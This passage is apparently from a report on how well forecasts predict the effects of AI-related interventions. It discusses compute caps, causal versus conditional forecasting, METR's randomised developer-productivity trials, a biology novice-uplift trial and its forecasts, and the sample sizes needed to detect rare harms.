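The formula of Whitfill and colleagues could be used to estimate the effect of slower compute growth. Suppose controls halve compute growth in one country, while compute elsewhere keeps growing fourfold a year. If developers in that country had to find all their own algorithms, their horizon would fall behind by about 0.89 doublings a year, which would leave a sixfold gap after three years. If they could copy every improvement made abroad, only their training compute would hold them back. Their horizon growth would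 then fall by about 26% instead of 50%, and the gap after three years would be about 2.6-fold.

AI developers often copy improvements from each other. Of the 17 improvements that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek, and he thinks companies tend to cite their own work too much. A national control should therefore have a smaller effect than a worldwide cap of the same size, and success in getting around a national control is weak evidence about the effect of a worldwide cap. This would be difficult to check against the record, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone is so wide that comparing one leading system from each country could not distinguish a 2.6-fold gap from a sixfold one. A useful comparison would need many systems, along with estimates of how fast Chinese developers' compute grew.

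### What if data ran short instead?

Forecasts of the effects of a data shortage are less developed. The Chinchilla formula predicts a gradual slowdown once text runs out, but it has no term for the discovery of better algorithms, so it can't show how research would respond. Fitting such a term would require a record of how much companies spend on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of that spending.

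Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in 2024 that better algorithms mainly help systems learn more from each token. If so, a compute shortage need not hold back progress. Beren Millidge argues instead that most past progress came from better data, in which case much depends on whether developers can keep improving it. Developers seem able to gain from filtering web text only once, but the problems and practice environments they use after pretraining may be easier to expand, particularly if AI systems help create them.

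A data shortage might also affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could become better than people at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check each attempt, but remain limited by a lack of data in other practical work. In that case AI research could keep accelerating while progress in other areas slowed, and a forecast based on coding benchmarks would miss the slowdown.

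## How well can anyone predict the effect of an intervention?

No government has tried a worldwide cap on compute, so nobody can check forecasts of its effect. Researchers have checked forecasts of many smaller interventions, from giving programmers an AI tool to giving poor families cash. The forecasters usually expected a larger effect than the researchers measured.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

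A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, while a causal forecast gives the chance of the first event if someone makes the second happen. The two forecasts differ when a third factor affects both events.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments are more likely to cap compute when it is fast. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that a dangerous capability appears by 2030.

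| Pace of progress | Chance that governments impose a cap | Chance of the capability with a cap | Chance without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| Slow | 20% | 10% | 20% |

The cap lowers the chance at either pace. But a world with a cap is probably one with fast progress, so the conditional forecast is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% if governments impose a cap, and only 34% if they don't. A reader who took this as the effect of the cap would conclude that caps are dangerous. The causal forecast leaves the odds of fast progress at one half under either policy, which gives 35% with a cap and 55% without. In symbols, with $Y$ for the capability, $X$ for the cap and $z$ for the pace of progress,

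$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X), \qquad P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z),$$

where $do(X)$ means that someone imposes the cap regardless of the pace.

Prediction markets pay out on observable events, so they can price the probability of an outcome given that an action happens, but not the effect of the action itself. Astral Codex Ten describes how AI forecasters could better estimate that effect, by answering the conditional question separately for every combination of background factors and then combining the answers. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

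The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause or includes a consequence of the intervention. For example, holding fixed the number of chips that companies buy after a cap would hide much of the cap's effect.

A randomised experiment avoids both problems because it assigns the intervention by chance, so nothing about a person or a task can influence the choice.

### A trial with software developers

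Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran the clearest test of this kind in AI, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can inspect and improve). Each developer listed real tasks their project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

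The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also described the design and the projects to outside experts and paid them for accurate forecasts of the result.

| Source | Change in completion time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
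|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers, after the study | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% longer, so it excludes every forecast in the table. A forecast of "no effect" would have missed by 19 percentage points, while the developers missed by 43 and the economists by 58. Their skill scores relative to "no effect" are about −1.3 and −2.1.

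The developers could roughly forecast how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they could not predict how AI would change those times, and a developer never sees the same task done both with and without it.

The experts had some reason for optimism because earlier experiments had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%, but the larger figure came from asking developers to write a very basic web server. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that they knew well and that averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, though the trial was too small to test each one properly. They warned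 that the result might not hold for later AI systems or for developers working in unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

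METR doesn't trust these figures, because more developers were now refusing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others from taking part.

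Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the trial covers only six tasks and measures a saving of one hour out of 12, or about 8%.

The first trial probably had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and also large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define.

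After the follow-up, METR thinks that AI tools probably now speed up these developers, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Its view of the first trial changed less. The developers' original forecast of a 24% speed-up is well within the interval for the returning group, so they may have correctly predicted a speed-up but expected it too early. Planning a 2025 budget around that forecast would still have been costly.

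### A trial in a biology laboratory

The second large trial with forecasts tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI systems of summer 2025. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks.

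Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median forecasts. The last column is the AI group's rate divided by the other group's.

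| Source | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Assumptions used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate group, but caution that the groups were small and the differences noisy. The superforecasters did better mostly because they expected few people to succeed with or without AI. They were barely better than the virologists at predicting the gap between the success rates with and without AI, which they put at eight percentage points and the virologists at ten.

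The forecasters clearly overestimated the success rate with AI. Their forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes, and there were four. The evidence that they were wrong about the ratio is much weaker, because their forecast of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval. With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time.

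The researchers also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. In that analysis, AI raised the success rate on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI probably helped somewhat, but the trial was too small to determine how much.

Written tests would have been a poor guide to the laboratory trial's result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Most of the difficulty in the laboratory trial may have been in the hands-on work, which may explain why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI system.

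Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of future trials with newer AI systems. After seeing the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected a 7% success rate with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Forecasters who had overestimated the effect of AI on people may now be underestimating it, as they usually have with AI's own capabilities.

### How well people predict experiments

Other fields have longer records of such predictions. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed every project posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of their own studies' results. The 100 projects drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy,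 and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) found across five studies that the predictions of 640 professional scientists were no better than simple rules such as "the intervention has no effect", and were often worse.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose three programmes raise test scores by 1, 2 and 3 points, and forecasters predict 4, 5 and 6. They rank the programmes perfectly, but each forecast is off by 3 points, whereas predicting no effect for every programme would be off by only 2 on average. Such forecasters could help a government pick the best of several programmes, but it shouldn't use their raw numbers to decide whether any of them is worth paying for. If the exaggeration is consistent, it can be estimated by comparing past forecasts with results, then subtracted from new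 forecasts.

### AI systems as predictors of experiments

AI systems show a similar pattern. Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature*, led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which GPT-4 simulated the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 predicted the real effects about as accurately as the pooled forecasts of people, and it also overestimated their size. *Predicting results of social science experiments using large language models*, a working version of the study, reports a correlation of 0.90 between simulated and real effects for unpublished experiments, whose results GPT-4 couldn't have seen in its training data.

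Survey experiments are an easy case, because an AI system only has to predict what people will say after reading a text. Results are more mixed elsewhere. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 chose the right outcome for about 78% of published field experiments in one test, but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that general AI systems scored 81% at predicting neuroscience results, while human neuroscientists scored 63%. These scores measure whether the system picked the right answer from a short list, which is easier than predicting how large an effect will be.

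In the newest large test, AI systems did have to predict the sizes of effects. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers more than 1,400 questions. In any such test, the measured effects differ from the true ones by chance, so even a perfect forecast would appear wrong. The paper subtracts the expected chance error where the studies report enough information to calculate it. The forecasts were "relatively well-calibrated", meaning that measured effects were generally larger where the AI systems had predicted larger ones. Forecasts that were always twice as large as they should be would also meet that standard, so the result is better evidence that the systems can rank effects than that they can predict sizes accurately.

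### Testing forecasts in simulated worlds

Those studies all concern experiments that someone ran, but most policy questions concern a single event that will happen only one way. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench don't test how well a forecaster predicts the effect of a decision, because, as *RehearsalBench* (2026) points out, they score forecasts of events that occur regardless of any decision. An AI forecaster can therefore match superforecasters on ordinary questions and still be poor at predicting what a decision would change.

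A test by the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expect gradual improvement. In mid-2026 they thought AI forecasters were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions, but they wouldn't guess how AI compared with an average intelligent person.

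Researchers have started to use simulated worlds because a simulation can run twice from the same starting point with only one thing changed. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses simulators whose rules the researchers know, so they can calculate the effect of any change exactly. *RehearsalBench* does something similar with a simulated customer-service centre. The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations.

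*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports early trials of the method in a game. An AI system forecasts an outcome, is told of an intervention, such as a change to a republican government or a gift of 500 gold, and forecasts again. The researchers score both forecasts against the version of the game in which the intervention happened. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts were much worse after it was told of the change of government. Its score stayed about the same when it was told of a change that altered nothing.

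That comparison suggests the conditional wording didn't confuse the AI system. It went wrong when it tried to predict the effect of the change, and its forecasts would have been better if it had ignored the news. This was one AI system and one intervention, and the paper says these runs are not a finished benchmark. A game also has fixed rules, while companies look for ways around a government cap on compute.

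### Why complex technical systems are harder

Changes to a technical system interact, so separate efficiency gains in AI training don't simply multiply. Ten possible changes form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations.

Interactions between changes also need larger samples to measure than the effect of a single change. Suppose researchers divide $N$ people equally among four groups, which get change A, change B, both or neither. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual results, comparing the half who got A with the half who didn't estimates A's effect with variance $4\sigma^2/N$. Estimating whether A works better alongside B requires comparing all four groups, and the variance is $16\sigma^2/N$. The researchers therefore need four times as many people to detect an interaction as large as the main effect, and sixteen times as many if it is half as large.

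AI systems also seem to predict interactions less accurately than main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. Some of that gap may come from the original studies, since small experiments often report interactions that aren't real.

People also adapt to an intervention. Developers in METR's second trial said they took on different kinds of work once they had AI agents, and worked on something else while an agent ran. Time per task then no longer measures productivity. A forecast based on first impressions would also have missed how opinions changed in the biology trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

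The intervention can also change during a trial. The biology trial's organisers gave the AI group access to GPT-5 when it came out on day 28, so they measured the effect of a mixture of systems.

Finally, some interventions offer few cases to compare. A trial can compare hundreds of tasks or people, but a worldwide cap on compute would leave no comparison group. Comparing countries gives only a handful of cases, and these aren't fully independent because developers in different countries copy from one another.

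### Testing instead of predicting

When forecasts of an intervention are this unreliable, organisations can test it on a small scale, and a randomised test gives the strongest evidence. An AI company could randomly give some research teams less compute and record what they achieve. That would directly measure how well researchers can make up for missing compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle from past data. But teams with little compute would learn from colleagues with plenty, so the test would understate the effect of a cap that applied to everyone.

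Randomised tests are also slow. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the biology trial reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading AI systems came out while the trial was running. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker written tests in between. Even on that schedule, a system released just after one trial began might wait six months for the next, which would last about two months. If the results then took six months to appear, as they did for the 2025 trial, the public would learn the system's effect about 14 months after its release.

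Staged introduction gives an intervention to a few people first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. If the order is random, the people still waiting serve as a comparison group. This works badly when volunteers go first, because they are usually more eager and more skilled than everyone else. It also misses effects that appear only when most people have the intervention, such as a rise in the number of faulty contributions a software project has to review.

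Recording forecasts before a test makes its result more informative, though it doesn't replace the test. Without recorded forecasts, experts could have said afterwards that they had always expected the biology trial to find little. The records show that most were surprised, and by how much. Researchers can also use them to learn whose forecasts deserve more weight next time. Recorded forecasts don't provide these benefits if no one ever measures the outcome, which is the case for most forecasts about large policies.

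An organisation can catch problems that small tests missed by monitoring a change after introducing it and reversing it if necessary. The monitoring data are seldom as good as a trial's. METR (2026) describes records of ordinary AI use as plentiful and cheap but distorted by who chooses to use AI and for what. It considers surveys a useful supplement but a flawed one, because people have trouble answering complex questions about quantities. After METR's first trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down, so a company that relied on asking its staff would have kept the tool.

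It also has to be possible to reverse course. A company that runs an AI system on its own computers can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result, but if it has published the trained parameters, other people will still have their copies. The biology researcher adds that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed will be late.

### Rare and permanent effects

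Small tests are least informative about the rare harms that people fear most. If $n$ people try something and nobody is harmed, the chance of harm could still be as high as about $3/n$ per person, because a harm with that chance would fail to appear about 5% of the time. A staged release to 1,000 people without an accident is therefore consistent with a risk of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 accidents among 100 million users.

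Randomised tests need even more people, because they have to detect a difference between groups. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Risk without the intervention | Risk with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 |

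For rare events, the number of people needed in each group to detect a doubling of the risk is roughly 24 divided by the original risk. Detecting a doubling from the biology trial's 6.6% would have taken about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

Researchers can instead measure a more common event that comes earlier in the chain, as the biology trial did by testing laboratory skills. They then have to use judgement to estimate how those skills affect the chance of a disaster. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%.

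After the forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's estimates, their answers moved closer together, and the median among those who answered both surveys fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their agreement doesn't show that the new figure is more accurate. Even if the yearly risk of such an outbreak never changed, telling 0.2% from 0.3% would take thousands of years of records, and a government deciding whether to restrict an AI system has to choose before the first outbreak.
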